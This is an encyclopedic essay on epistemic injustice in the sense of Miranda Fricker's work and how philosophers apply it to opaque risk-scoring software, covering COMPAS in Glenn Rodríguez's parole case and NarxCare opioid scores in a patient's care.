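# Epistemic injustice in machine learning and generative AI

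## What epistemic injustice is and how the idea reached AI ethics

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two kinds in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice about a speaker's social identity leads a hearer to give the speaker less credibility than they deserve. Hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice happens when an unfair gap in shared concepts keeps people from understanding or communicating an important experience of their own. Fricker had dealings between people in mind, but since about 2022 philosophers and AI researchers have applied the same terms to software that scores prisoners and patients, sorts people into profiles, and writes text. Whether the terms fit such software depends on the exact conditions Fricker set for each kind.

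### Testimonial injustice

"Testimonial Injustice", the opening chapter of Fricker (2007), takes its main example from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young Black man, Tom Robinson, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat Ewell led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a machinery accident in boyhood. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely disbelieve his testimony, rather than cynically convicting a man they privately think is innocent. When Robinson says that he did odd jobs for Ewell because he felt sorry for her, he loses what little trust he had, because in that town a Black man may not pity a white woman.

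Fricker defines testimonial injustice narrowly. The hearer must believe the speaker less than the evidence of the speaker's truthfulness warrants (a credibility deficit), and prejudice must be the cause. In the central kind of case, the prejudice is about a social identity such as race, sex or class. Fricker calls the resulting injustice systematic because this kind of prejudice follows a person from the courtroom to the workplace and the polling station. Science journal referees who dogmatically dislike a certain research method also do a testimonial injustice to researchers who use it, but she calls this injustice incidental because the dislike doesn't expose them to legal, economic or political injustice elsewhere.

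For Fricker, underrating what someone says is an injustice only if prejudice causes it; otherwise it is an error. She imagines an ethicist who looks up an academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and therefore discounts what he says about moral philosophy. The academic is in fact an ethicist employed by a medical department. He has suffered what later writers call an epistemic harm, a lowering of his standing as a knower, but no injustice. Fricker holds this view even if the web search was hopelessly careless, since a stupid mistake is not an insult, though she grants that others may prefer to speak of a weak form of injustice. Anyone who wants to apply the concept to a database error has to answer the objection this example raises.

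Credibility excess, which means believing a source more than its reliability warrants, does not count either. Patients who overrate their family doctor's knowledge may burden him without slighting him. Fricker allows one exception, when the effects accumulate. If everybody flatters a member of a ruling elite from childhood, he may grow so dogmatic that the flattery has damaged him as a knower.

### Hermeneutical injustice

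In the mid-1970s, Carmita Wood left her job in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics after a professor there had repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances. When a claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years, Wood did not know how to describe what had happened, according to the writer Susan Brownmiller's account, quoted in the University of Canberra publication BroadAgenda. Women who took up her case looked for a name for such treatment, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

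The investigator may have been willing to believe Wood, but Wood lacked a concept that both of them could use. Such a gap can also keep people from understanding their own experience. In the late 1960s Wendy Sanford learned about what is now called postnatal depression in a women's discussion group, and realised that she and her husband had been blaming her for it as if it were a personal failing.

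A missing concept is an injustice only if it puts someone at a disadvantage in understanding or explaining an experience that matters to them, and only if it arises from what Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation, meaning that the person's group has had less than an equal part in making shared meanings. Before the germ theory of disease, sick people could not make sense of much that happened to them, but nobody had shut them out of making the concepts they needed. The professor, like Wood, lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but lost nothing by it. Fricker had already written in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) that unequal power can prejudice the whole practice by which a society understands its experiences.

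No individual need be at fault here. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, stresses that a hearer may sincerely try to understand and still fail. Patient listening helps a little, but the injustice will recur until the underlying inequality ends.

A hermeneutical injustice is harder to recognise while it is happening. Wood's case looks clear now partly because the term her side used came to be accepted. In *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, the philosopher John Christman (2012) raises the case of people who feel estranged from a healthy limb and ask surgeons to amputate it. Doctors who refuse may be failing to recognise a genuine interest that still lacks a vocabulary, or they may be right to turn down an idiosyncratic wish, and Christman thinks nobody can yet say which.

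### Discrimination and distribution

Both of Fricker's kinds of epistemic injustice involve wrongly downgrading or disadvantaging someone as a knower. In *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010), David Coady argued for another concept, based on the idea that a society can distribute knowledge, information and education unfairly, just as it can distribute money unfairly. A child whom the authorities keep out of school is wronged as a knower, although nobody has disbelieved what the child said. Coady held that such injustices matter in their own right and do not reduce to the unfair distribution of other goods.

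In 2007 Fricker had resisted treating credibility as a good to be distributed fairly. Wealth and health care raise puzzles about fair shares because they can be scarce and people compete for them. She argued that credibility is generally not scarce, and that a hearer owes each speaker as much belief as the evidence supports. Coady replies that credibility does become scarce when two people contradict each other and the hearer has to choose between them. Robinson's trial is such a case, and Fricker's own description of it as a zero-sum contest is hard to reconcile with her general claim.

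By 2017 Fricker had partly accepted Coady's point. She agreed that unfair distribution of epistemic goods wrongs people as knowers, so it falls under her original definition. She therefore relabelled testimonial and hermeneutical injustice as "discriminatory epistemic injustice" and asked philosophers to keep that narrower category strict.

Discrimination and unfair distribution usually, but not always, go together. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, take an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. A teacher assumes that her Black pupil knows less than his classmates and gives him extra help. She also applies on his behalf for a scholarship meant for children of single parents who rent their homes. When he tells her that he lives with both parents and that they own their house, she does not believe him. He gains resources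 even though she discriminates against him. This is the best argument for keeping discrimination separate from distribution, but distribution still matters. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* reports the complaint that focusing too narrowly on prejudice leaves philosophers ill-equipped to say who should get which epistemic resources.

### The deceiver

Fricker wants to keep the category strict, above all about intention. She considers a case in which one person lies to another so that he will disbelieve a third, and takes her example from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, and Marge Sherwood, who was about to marry Dickie, suspects Ripley. Ripley makes dismissive or falsely sympathetic remarks about Marge to Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, playing on the sexism of the 1950s, until the father takes her well-founded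 suspicion for the hysteria of a lovelorn woman.

Greenleaf does Marge a testimonial injustice, but on Fricker's account Ripley does not, because he never misjudges her. He knows that her suspicion is sound, which is why he needs Greenleaf to reject it. Fricker proposes calling his conduct a kind of gaslighting through a third person. She does not think it a lesser wrong, but she worries that a term covering both men would obscure what she wanted people to notice, a sincere judgement clouded by prejudice. Deliberate attacks on credibility are routine in political campaigns and merit their own classification.

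For Fricker, Greenleaf's sincerity does not excuse him, because she assumes that prejudiced thinking is almost always culpable to some degree. His prejudice also makes Marge's loss of credibility an injustice in the strict sense. If Ripley had forged a letter and fooled a man who was not sexist, Marge would still have lost credibility, but through the hearer's innocent error, and only Ripley would be to blame.

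### Two objections

Gloria Origgi and Serena Ciranna doubt that testimonial injustice harms the victim's knowledge. Robinson knows what happened at the Ewells' house both before and after the jury disbelieves him, while the jurors end up knowing less than they could have. On this view, he suffers a terrible moral and social wrong, but not an especially epistemic one.

Fricker answers that people pass on knowledge as well as possess it, and the jury attacks Robinson's capacity to pass it on. This primary harm occurs every time. A secondary harm may follow, such as losing confidence in a belief, or in one's own mind after years of dismissal. To separate the wrong from its consequences, Jeremy Wanderer gives the example of a swimmer who ignores a lifeguard's shark warning out of prejudice and is killed by a shark. The lifeguard still has the knowledge and suffers none of the practical damage,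 but the swimmer has wronged the lifeguard as an informant.

Some defenders of Fricker connect knowing more closely to being credited as a knower. They treat knowing as partly a status that a community grants, so persistently refusing someone that status also reduces their knowledge. But if knowing were only a matter of being counted as a knower, people whom nobody credits would know nothing, and saying so would be no injustice. Fricker makes this point against the idea that knowledge reduces to power. Her more modest answer is enough, and it doesn't imply that Robinson loses his knowledge.

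The other objection, relayed in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024), is that Fricker did not fully acknowledge Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her. Patricia Hill Collins had developed a theory of knowledge that starts from Black women's lived experience, shared through relationships and community and tested through dialogue. Outside that tradition, the decolonial scholar Gayatri Spivak had argued in 1988 that elites presume to speak for the people they disenfranchise, and so control even the means of resistance. The criticism also applies to the Carmita Wood example. Saying that "women" lacked words for their experience leaves out women of colour's history of resisting sexual harassment at work, and the way racism and sexism combine.

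Kay and colleagues accept these limitations but keep Fricker's framework because they find it expressive and because later work on algorithms has drawn on it. Symons and Alvarado add that earlier thinkers informed Fricker's work, and that her contribution was to distinguish the unjust lowering of a person's standing as a knower from related wrongs. Neither reply settles whether Fricker gave earlier thinkers enough credit, since a framework can be useful even if its author doesn't fully acknowledge its sources. The point about race and sex also matters in practice, because an analyst who checks for prejudice against women, and then separately for prejudice against Black people, can miss what happens to Black women.

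### From hearers to institutions and programs

Elizabeth Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, extended the concept to the rules, lists and procedures that largely determine, before anyone speaks, who will be believed. As Christman summarises her argument, she separates transactional injustice, which one person does to another in an exchange, from structural injustice, which appears at the level of institutions and society. She names three sources of credibility deficit that individual virtue cannot cure: groups have unequal access to markers of credibility, such as a good education; people favour their own group; and people who spend time together come to share an outlook, which she calls the shared reality bias. Each habit can be harmless in one person, but in a segregated society they add up to the regular disbelief of whole groups. Since the individuals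 involved may not see the connection, urging them to listen better will do little. Anderson instead proposes integrating diverse institutions and people in inquiry. Christman cautions that such measures fail when the people living under them do not share their purpose, as he thinks has happened with affirmative action in the United States.

Fricker retells a case imagined by Anderson in which a court keeps calling the same white men as expert witnesses because nobody has updated its list for years. The court has not disbelieved the missing experts, since it never asked them anything. Fricker accepts this as a testimonial injustice, provided the idea stays tied to possible encounters. If one of the missing experts spoke up uninvited and the court discounted what she said, the court would then be a hearer. Her 2007 account of power had already left room for extending the idea to cases without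 a hearer. It held that power can work with no particular agent behind it, as when members of a group do not vote because they have absorbed the idea that people like them are not political. In a lecture, *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she argued that police forces, juries and complaints panels themselves need the virtue of testimonial justice, since citizens who cannot get a fair hearing cannot contest wrongful treatment and so are not politically free.

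Machine learning uses examples to build sorting devices far more elaborate than an out-of-date list. Engineers give a program many past cases, such as prisoners' records and whether each prisoner later reoffended, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes. Officials can then use it to score new prisoners. Generative AI is trained on enormous amounts of text, images, audio or video and produces new material that resembles what it was trained on. A chatbot, for example, assembles its answers piece by piece from statistical patterns in human writing.

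In *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023), the philosopher Ramón Alvarado gives a reason for applying theories of knowledge to such systems. He calls AI an epistemic technology, meaning a technology for handling knowledge, because people design it for inquiry and it works on data through operations such as prediction and analysis. The definition is this specific because a broader one, covering anything that helps people acquire knowledge, would include the coffee maker in a laboratory. A system that gets its predictions wrong is still an epistemic technology. Kay and colleagues rely on this description when they say that algorithms, as well as people, can contribute to epistemic injustice.

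The description counts software among the things that shape what people believe about one another, but that does not make software a hearer. A microscope is also an instrument of inquiry, and it does not judge whether anyone is honest. Testimonial injustice, as Fricker defined it, requires a hearer who sincerely misjudges a speaker out of prejudice. When a program scores a prisoner's file, it is unclear who the hearer is, and the prisoner may never have had the chance to say anything. It is also unclear where the prejudice is. It may be in the past decisions that engineers used as training examples, in the questions on a form, or in an official who trusts the score over the prisoner's word. There may also be no prejudice, only a mistake like the ethicist's careless web search.

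## Opaque decision systems: Symons and Alvarado's argument

For Fricker, a careless web search that lowers someone's standing is a mistake and no more. Symons and Alvarado agree that an epistemic harm need not be unjust. But their 2022 paper, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that software whose workings people cannot inspect is prone to causing harms that are. It covers machine learning, statistical modelling and similar techniques, and its argument comes to this:

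1. Wrongly lowering someone's standing as a knower harms that person, even if they lose nothing else.
2. Opaque software keeps people from understanding or contesting the decisions it supports.
3. Institutions that use such software tend to trust its output over the word of a subordinate.
4. When someone's standing falls wrongly, and because of their subordinate position, the harm is an injustice.

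It follows that institutions which use opaque software on the people beneath them are liable to do those people an epistemic injustice.

The first premise depends on Symons and Alvarado's view that a person's dignity consists largely in the capacity to understand, reason and interpret, so treating someone as less capable than they are is already a harm. Their example of such a harm without material loss is Chris, the television pupil whose teacher underrates him and gives him extra help. He might decide that the help is worth the condescension, but he can weigh the two only if he recognises the condescension as a harm. The example is still compatible with treating credibility as a good that people can have too little of. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026), which builds on Symons and Alvarado, treats credibility this way and proposes indices to track deficits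 over time. Such an index could record a credibility deficit for Chris even though he receives extra help.

The second premise concerns opacity, a term that the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced in 2004 for computational processes that people cannot follow. Sometimes a company keeps its formula secret. Sometimes the formula is available but few people have the training to read it. A system can also be too complex for anyone to understand, including its makers, as often happens with neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. A single system can be opaque in all these ways. Symons and Alvarado worry about the loss of recourse. If a prejudiced witness testifies at a trial, a lawyer can use the transcript to challenge the testimony on appeal, but a prisoner who doesn't know how a program weighed his answers has nothing comparable to challenge.

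### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Their main case is Glenn Rodríguez, who was sixteen when he took part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead. He was serving a sentence for second-degree murder in New York when he wrote to Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, who told his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). By 2016 he had volunteered with a youth programme for eleven years, trained dogs to assist wounded veterans for four and a half, and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board turned him down that July, listing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct" among its significant concerns.

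COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program from Northpointe, which trades as equivant. It converts the answers to a questionnaire into risk scores. The prisoner answers some of the questions and an official answers the rest. Northpointe treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret. New York's version used two inputs, the official disciplinary record and question 19, to assess prison misconduct. Question 19 asked the evaluator whether the person appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes".

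Rodríguez had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds, and they let him see their results. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Officials then reassessed another prisoner and changed only his answer to that question, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez also found men who had been violent within the past two years but had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had answered "no" to question 19. Symons and Alvarado caution that without the formula nobody can be certain that this question skewed Rodríguez's score, but the reassessment was about as close to a controlled experiment as a prisoner could get.

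Rodríguez complained in writing to a supervisor at the prison. In September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator wrote back that the answer "should be changed" and that the original assessment must not go before the board again, but no new assessment followed. Rodríguez wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, without result. In January 2017 he appeared before the board with the same score and told the commissioners that it did not represent who he was. They questioned him in detail about the robbery, remarked that he was still young enough to rebuild his life, and granted him parole. He left prison in mid-May, according to Wexler's shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017). He has since worked for the Center for Community Alternatives, where he became director of juvenile facilities and reentry.

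### Who was wronged

Symons and Alvarado call the beginning of this story a hermeneutical injustice. Secrecy kept Rodríguez from understanding what had happened to him, and at first he did not realise that an explanation was out of his reach. He partly overcame this through detective work. They find a testimonial harm in what came next. In their version, the supervisor agreed with Rodríguez and wrote to the prison system and the people in charge of COMPAS, urging them to reassess the score. Nothing changed, so Symons and Alvarado conclude that the institution gave the supervisor's word less credibility than the program's output.

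The testimonial part looks weaker in Wexler's *Washington Monthly* account. The coordinator addressed the letter to Rodríguez himself, and there is no record of anyone reading it and disbelieving it. The prison may have trusted its software over its staff, or an office may just never have redone a form. Testimonial injustice requires a hearer who gives a speaker too little credit, and the unanswered letter doesn't show that there was one. The July hearing is a better candidate, since Rodríguez appeared before the commissioners with a clean ten-year record and they still cited a misconduct score that contradicted it.

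The hermeneutical label is also open to doubt. Carmita Wood lacked a concept for what her professor had done, but Rodríguez had the concepts he needed to say that an official had ticked the wrong box. He lacked information, and withholding information looks more like the unfair distribution that Coady described. Symons and Alvarado partly answer this by arguing that recognising the harm can take expertise that few people have. Journalists at ProPublica had concluded that being Black raised a defendant's COMPAS score even after they allowed for criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found that the journalists had probably assumed the wrong relation between age and the score, an error that the secrecy of the formula had helped to hide. If professional data journalists could not establish how the program treated people,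 those people had little chance of working it out themselves. One could add that prisoners have no say in what counts as a notable disciplinary issue, and exclusion from making such categories is close to what Fricker meant by marginalisation.

The commissioners did not know how COMPAS worked either. Symons and Alvarado accept that its opacity also lowered the standing of the commissioners and Rodríguez's lawyer as knowers. But they regard the board's loss as a modest harm, because the board took part voluntarily and was not subject to the result. They reserve the word "injustice" for what happened to the prisoner.

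This distinction matters in law. Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin after COMPAS ranked him as high risk, and he claimed a right to examine how it had done so. Wexler explains in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that the state's supreme court found no violation of due process, partly because the judge had no more access to the trade secrets than Loomis did. On Symons and Alvarado's view, that reasoning fails because only Loomis went to prison, even though he and the judge were equally ignorant.

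### The art historian

Their other extended example is hypothetical and involves comfortable academics. A rival university has offered a job to an art historian, and her dean must decide whether to make a counter-offer. Analytics software predicts that her departure would not affect the university's reputation. The head of her department insists that it would be a serious loss, but the dean relies on the software.

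The art historian has published four essays in edited volumes or exhibition catalogues, three highly cited articles from four years ago, and two more recent articles. This is a good record by the standards of her discipline. But the indexing services that supply data to such software often leave out catalogues, and citations are a weaker measure of quality in art history than in engineering. The department head suspects that the program applies the standards of the sciences, but cannot prove it because the vendor keeps its methods secret.

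To show that this is an injustice as well as a harm, Symons and Alvarado replace the software with a person. Suppose the dean had hired a consultant who knew nothing about art history and relied on a checklist and a calculator. Preferring the consultant's total to the department head's judgement would be an obvious mistake, and the head could dispute the checklist line by line. Symons and Alvarado call it an epistemic injustice when someone with institutional power overrides an expert subordinate in favour of a non-expert for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. They consider this case mild because the head keeps the same salary and status.

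They also concede that if the software really can assess the art historian better than an unaided colleague can, the head should defer to it and has suffered no harm. The complaint about credibility therefore depends on accuracy, which data scientists already measure. But the accuracy that matters is for cases like this one, not the average. A program could outperform department heads across a whole university and still be wrong about art historians, in which case this head deserves more credit than the program's average accuracy would justify. Average accuracy has the same limitation in prisons and jails. UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examined the predictive accuracy and reliability of COMPAS over four years at a jail in New Mexico. Such a study can establish how often scores are right, but not whether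 somebody ticked the wrong box on a particular man's form.

Alvarado has since seemed to go further, arguing in the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* that harm can occur even when an algorithm is better than a person at the task. The two positions are compatible if they concern different losses. A department head who rightly defers to superior software has no complaint about credibility, but may still lose the ability to understand and question decisions about the department. It is less clear whether that loss wrongs anybody. Patients who defer to a surgeon lose something similar, and most do not think the surgeon has treated them unjustly.

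### Is a subordinate position enough?

Symons and Alvarado say that an epistemic injustice occurs when someone's standing is wrongly reduced "in virtue of one's marginal or subordinate social position". Fricker required prejudice, and in her central cases the prejudice is about a social identity. Being junior to a dean is not that kind of identity. Organisations often wrongly overrule junior people, so if every such error counts, the term will cover many ordinary workplace decisions. The dean may also have a reason that does concern knowledge, though a poor one, such as trusting a sales pitch that promised objective results. The error would then be much like the careless web search.

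The best reply draws on Fricker's category of incidental injustice, which includes the case of journal referees with a prejudice against a research method. Symons and Alvarado describe how vendors contrast their unbiased data with the intuitive, supposedly unreliable judgements of department heads and other subordinates. A dean who has absorbed that contrast may discount what department heads say because it comes from department heads. One test is how the dean responds when the head explains about the exhibition catalogues. Checking the explanation would suggest that the dean was merely mistaken, while dismissing it as special pleading would show a local prejudice. The example as written is consistent with either response.

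The reply is stronger for prisoners, because people with convictions still face distrust after they leave prison, in courtrooms and job interviews. Fricker called this kind of prejudice systematic. The definition can therefore cover Rodríguez without covering every employee whose boss is wrong, but only if prejudice is restored as a condition.

### Secret or unknowable?

Symons and Alvarado suggest that data-driven systems are opaque in a way that "no amount of education" can overcome, but this describes COMPAS poorly. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS is not a machine learning system. Northpointe developed it from sociological research, and its guide for practitioners presents the violent-crime score as a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as age and history of violence. Rudin and colleagues used public records from Broward County, Florida, to reconstruct part of the program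 and found that its scores do not fall linearly with age, although the guide implies that they do. The questionnaire has 137 items, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most are not predictors in the risk model.

In its defence, the company describes an even simpler program. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, report its claim that COMPAS is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They also quote the company as saying that every agency using the program "already has full access" to the variables and the logic. If so, New York's prison authorities could have found out what question 19 did. A student with a term of statistics could probably follow the formula if they were allowed to see it. Symons and Alvarado partly concede the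 point in a footnote, which puts trade secrecy "at the root" of the injustice to Rodríguez.

Symons and Alvarado could answer that secrecy is one of the kinds of opacity they list, and that on the day of a hearing it makes no difference to the prisoner why he can't see the formula. For a neural network, disclosing the formula might not help him. These points are fair, but the cause of the opacity affects who is to blame and how to fix it. The maker of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, gives defendants access to its source code under a protective order, and Wexler reports that it claimed more than half of the American market. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple public rules, using little more than age and past offences, predicted reoffending as well as secret or complicated models did. Northpointe and its government customers could have chosen a system open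 to inspection, so the moral complaint against them is stronger than the complaint against the technology.

However, publishing the formula might not have been enough to help Rodríguez. Wexler's two accounts of his case differ. In The New York Times, she wrote that without the weights he could not persuade anyone to correct the error, and Rudin and colleagues give a similar account. In her longer article, he did persuade the coordinator, who agreed in writing, but the score was not changed. In that version, both he and the prison knew what was wrong, and he still needed an official with a duty to correct it.

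### Software and other bureaucracies

The paper's most ambitious claim is that this kind of injustice is specific to data-driven, automated technology. Symons and Alvarado take the term "technology-specific" from the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, who classified moral problems by their connection to the internet. A problem is technology-specific if the technology is necessary and sufficient for it. Computer hacking depends on computers, but they are not sufficient for it, because they can exist without being hacked. The internet was sufficient to raise questions about fair access, but it was not necessary, because libraries had already raised the same questions.

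Symons and Alvarado's own examples count against this claim. They say that using opaque software to sort handwritten addresses is unproblematic, so opacity is not sufficient for the harm. In their example of the consultant with a checklist, the consultant wrongs the department head without using any software, so the harm does not require software.

Human decision-makers can be just as hard to question. Rudin and colleagues call a judge's thought processes a black box too, with inconsistent and error-prone results. For *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Vera Institute of Justice researchers reviewed 168 transcripts of hearings at which New York's board had refused parole. In 85 percent of them, the prisoner had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained only refusals, so it can't show how often the board follows the scores. But it does show that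 commissioners set aside favourable scores many times, just as they set aside Rodríguez's unfavourable one in January 2017. This casts some doubt on the premise that institutions prefer the software's output, since the board seems to have relied on COMPAS when it chose to.

Prisoners can sometimes challenge a score. In 2021 the Supreme Court of the State of New York granted the petition of another prisoner, Efrain Rodriguez, whose case raised both a COMPAS issue and the question of whether the board had given detailed enough reasons.

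Symons and Alvarado make a better argument when they compare such systems to a loaded gun. Bringing a gun into a bar fight changes how much harm results and of what kind, even though the gun didn't start the fight. COMPAS changed the harm to Rodríguez in a similar way. The answer to Question 19 was one official's opinion, and the program turned it into a number. A commissioner who read that an evaluator thought Rodríguez had disciplinary issues could have looked at his clean record and asked why. A commissioner who read only "high risk" could not tell that there was an opinion to question. A paper scoring sheet could hide an opinion in the same way, although anyone holding the sheet could work backwards from the total.

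This supports a more modest claim than the one about specificity. In *Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare*, Byrnes and Spear (2023) make a similarly modest claim about medicine, arguing that algorithmic support worsens existing gaps in knowledge and power between patients and those who treat them. Mollema (2025) lists opacity as only one source of epistemic injustice in AI, alongside automated prejudice and bureaucratic violence. In New York, the prison hierarchy predated COMPAS, and the program made the hierarchy's decisions harder to challenge. The board was still using a version of it in 2023, when Fordham Law News (2023) reported that the law professor Martha Rayner had criticised it for the same lack of transparency.

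## Risk scores and profiling: lost credibility and missing concepts

Glenn Rodríguez could challenge his risk score with ten years of clean conduct, but a patient in pain often has only her word. In July 2020 an American hospital discharged Kathryn, a woman with severe abdominal pain from endometriosis, and told her that she did not seem aware of "how high some risk scores are in your chart". The scores came from NarxCare, a commercial program that rates patients' use of opioids and other controlled drugs. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her and pharmacies turned her away. Kathryn had never misused drugs. She eventually worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had raised her score, but she found no way to clear her record.

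The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, takes this case from Maia Szalavitz's reporting in *Wired*. Pozzi argues that because of the score, Kathryn lost both medical care and her credibility when she spoke about her own body.

### What the score contains

American states record prescriptions for controlled drugs in databases called prescription drug monitoring programmes, and NarxCare converts a patient's entries into scores. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US programmes have adopted NarxCare.

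*NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), a manual from the software's maker, Bamboo Health, describes two types of score, both running from 000 to 999. Narx Scores rate a patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. For narcotics, the program ranks the patient against others in the database on dose, prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions, and takes a weighted average in which dose counts for half. One sample patient has values of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 57 for overlaps, 84 for opioid dose and 0 for sedative dose. With weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, the average is 504 divided by 8, or 63. The last digit of the score is the number of active prescriptions. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

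The other type, the Overdose Risk Score, estimates the likelihood of accidental death by overdose. It comes from a logistic regression, the method the maker of COMPAS says it uses. The developers fitted it to the records of more than 5,000 people who had died of an overdose and 500,000 who had not. All nine inputs come from prescription records, and the total opioid dose over the past year carries the most weight.

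Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, follows the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva in giving a different list of inputs, which includes the distance a patient travels, the method of payment, criminal history and past sexual abuse. She cites these inputs to support her claim that the scores disadvantage women and heavily policed minorities. The manual, published eight months after her papers, contradicts this list for the version then in general use, so that part of her claim needs other evidence.

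Prescription records can still mislead. The manual's own examples include a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year, perhaps because his clinic rotated its staff or he had to rely on urgent care. Medicines that treat opioid addiction also count towards the dose, so getting treatment can raise a patient's overdose score.

### A marker of trustworthiness

Chronic pain often has no visible cause, such as a broken bone on an X-ray, so the doctor has to decide how far to believe the patient's report. Fricker calls the cues people use for such decisions "markers of trustworthiness". Being a gentleman was one in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi argues that clinicians now use NarxCare scores as such a marker.

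The manual encourages clinicians to look at Narx Scores early in an appointment and notes that many health systems display them beside the patient's vital signs. A doctor may therefore see the number before the patient has said anything. The manual also warns against using the scores as the sole reason for refusing medication. But Pozzi argues that doctors who prescribe opioids to a high-scoring patient do so at their own risk, since they can lose their licence if they gain a reputation for overprescribing.

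Pozzi accepts that doctors can have good reasons to disbelieve a patient, but she doesn't think the score is one of them, because it rests on correlations across a population and reveals little about whether this patient is telling the truth. She also thinks the harm is structural, in Anderson's sense. A colleague can notice and correct one doctor's prejudice, but a misleading score affects the patient at every hospital and pharmacy that consults it.

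Her evidence about clinicians comes largely from interview studies published between 2014 and 2017. One doctor described checking the database as "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the checks secret from patients. Another would leave the room, read the report, and confront anyone who seemed to be lying. These interviews appear to concern the prescription reports, not the NarxCare scores. They support the claim that doctors judge patients' honesty by prescription records, but a plain list of prescriptions could have the same effect as a score. It is still unclear how much the score adds to a doctor's suspicion.

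### How accurate is it?

Doctors might be right to weigh the score against a patient's word if it were an excellent guide to drug problems, but in a later test in another state, the overdose model did barely better than chance. It flagged 63 percent of the people who had died of an overdose and 59 percent of those who had not. Because the test included about 400 deaths and 32,000 survivors, there was roughly one death for every 76 people flagged. According to the manual, however, 52 percent of the people flagged in this test had died of an overdose, as had 75 percent of those flagged in the training data. Both percentages match the manual's other statistics only if deaths and survivors are assumed to be equal in number.

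High scores do carry some information. In the same test, the odds of death were 4.4 times as high for people who scored 600 or more as for people who scored below 200. Even so, only about 13 of the 313 people who scored 600 or more had died. Bamboo Health points to the small sample and to the growing share of deaths from illegal opioids, which prescription databases do not record.

Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* describes research by a clinical trials network of the National Institute on Drug Abuse that found the Narcotic Score effective as an initial screener. Such a screener helps a doctor decide whom to question further, but Kathryn's hospital used her scores to end the conversation.

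Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the overdose model from the manual, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. In their versions, between 1 and 32 percent of flagged patients had the predicted outcome, far below the advertised 75 percent. The comparison is unfair to the company in one respect, because the 75 percent figure assumes that half the patients died, while Wang and colleagues predicted rarer outcomes. These were addiction treatment (about one patient in a hundred) and opioid-related diagnoses (about one in nine). They acknowledge that the data and outcomes differ. They object that outsiders cannot find out what explains the discrepancy, but they do not claim that the scores are wrong.

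### Prejudice or too much trust in computers?

A doctor who disbelieves a truthful patient because of a weak score commits a testimonial injustice, in Fricker's sense, only if the disbelief comes from prejudice. Patrik Hummel (2026) makes this point against Pozzi in *Privilege Under Review*. Researchers have documented automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, among clinicians, but a doctor with this bias may not be prejudiced against the patient. Hummel objects that writers on medical AI often presume prejudice without investigating why the doctor disbelieved the patient. He adds that some discounting of patients' testimony is justified, and may become more so if medical AI improves.

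Pozzi's standard is looser than Fricker's. Pozzi asks whether the doctor's reasons are "epistemically invalid", and treats prejudice as one example of an invalid reason. In *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, she briefly summarizes her argument and lists automation bias first among her reasons for not judging patients by their scores. By Fricker's standard, overrating software is only a mistake unless prejudice is involved.

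The stigma of addiction, which Pozzi also mentions, better supports the stricter charge. A doctor who reads a high score may begin to see the patient as an addict, and many people expect addicts to lie. The score can trigger a prejudice the doctor already holds even if the score itself contains none. Pozzi does not show that Kathryn's doctors thought this way. A later article, *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2025), makes the more cautious and more defensible claim that testimonial injustice might result if clinicians uncritically believe the system over the patient.

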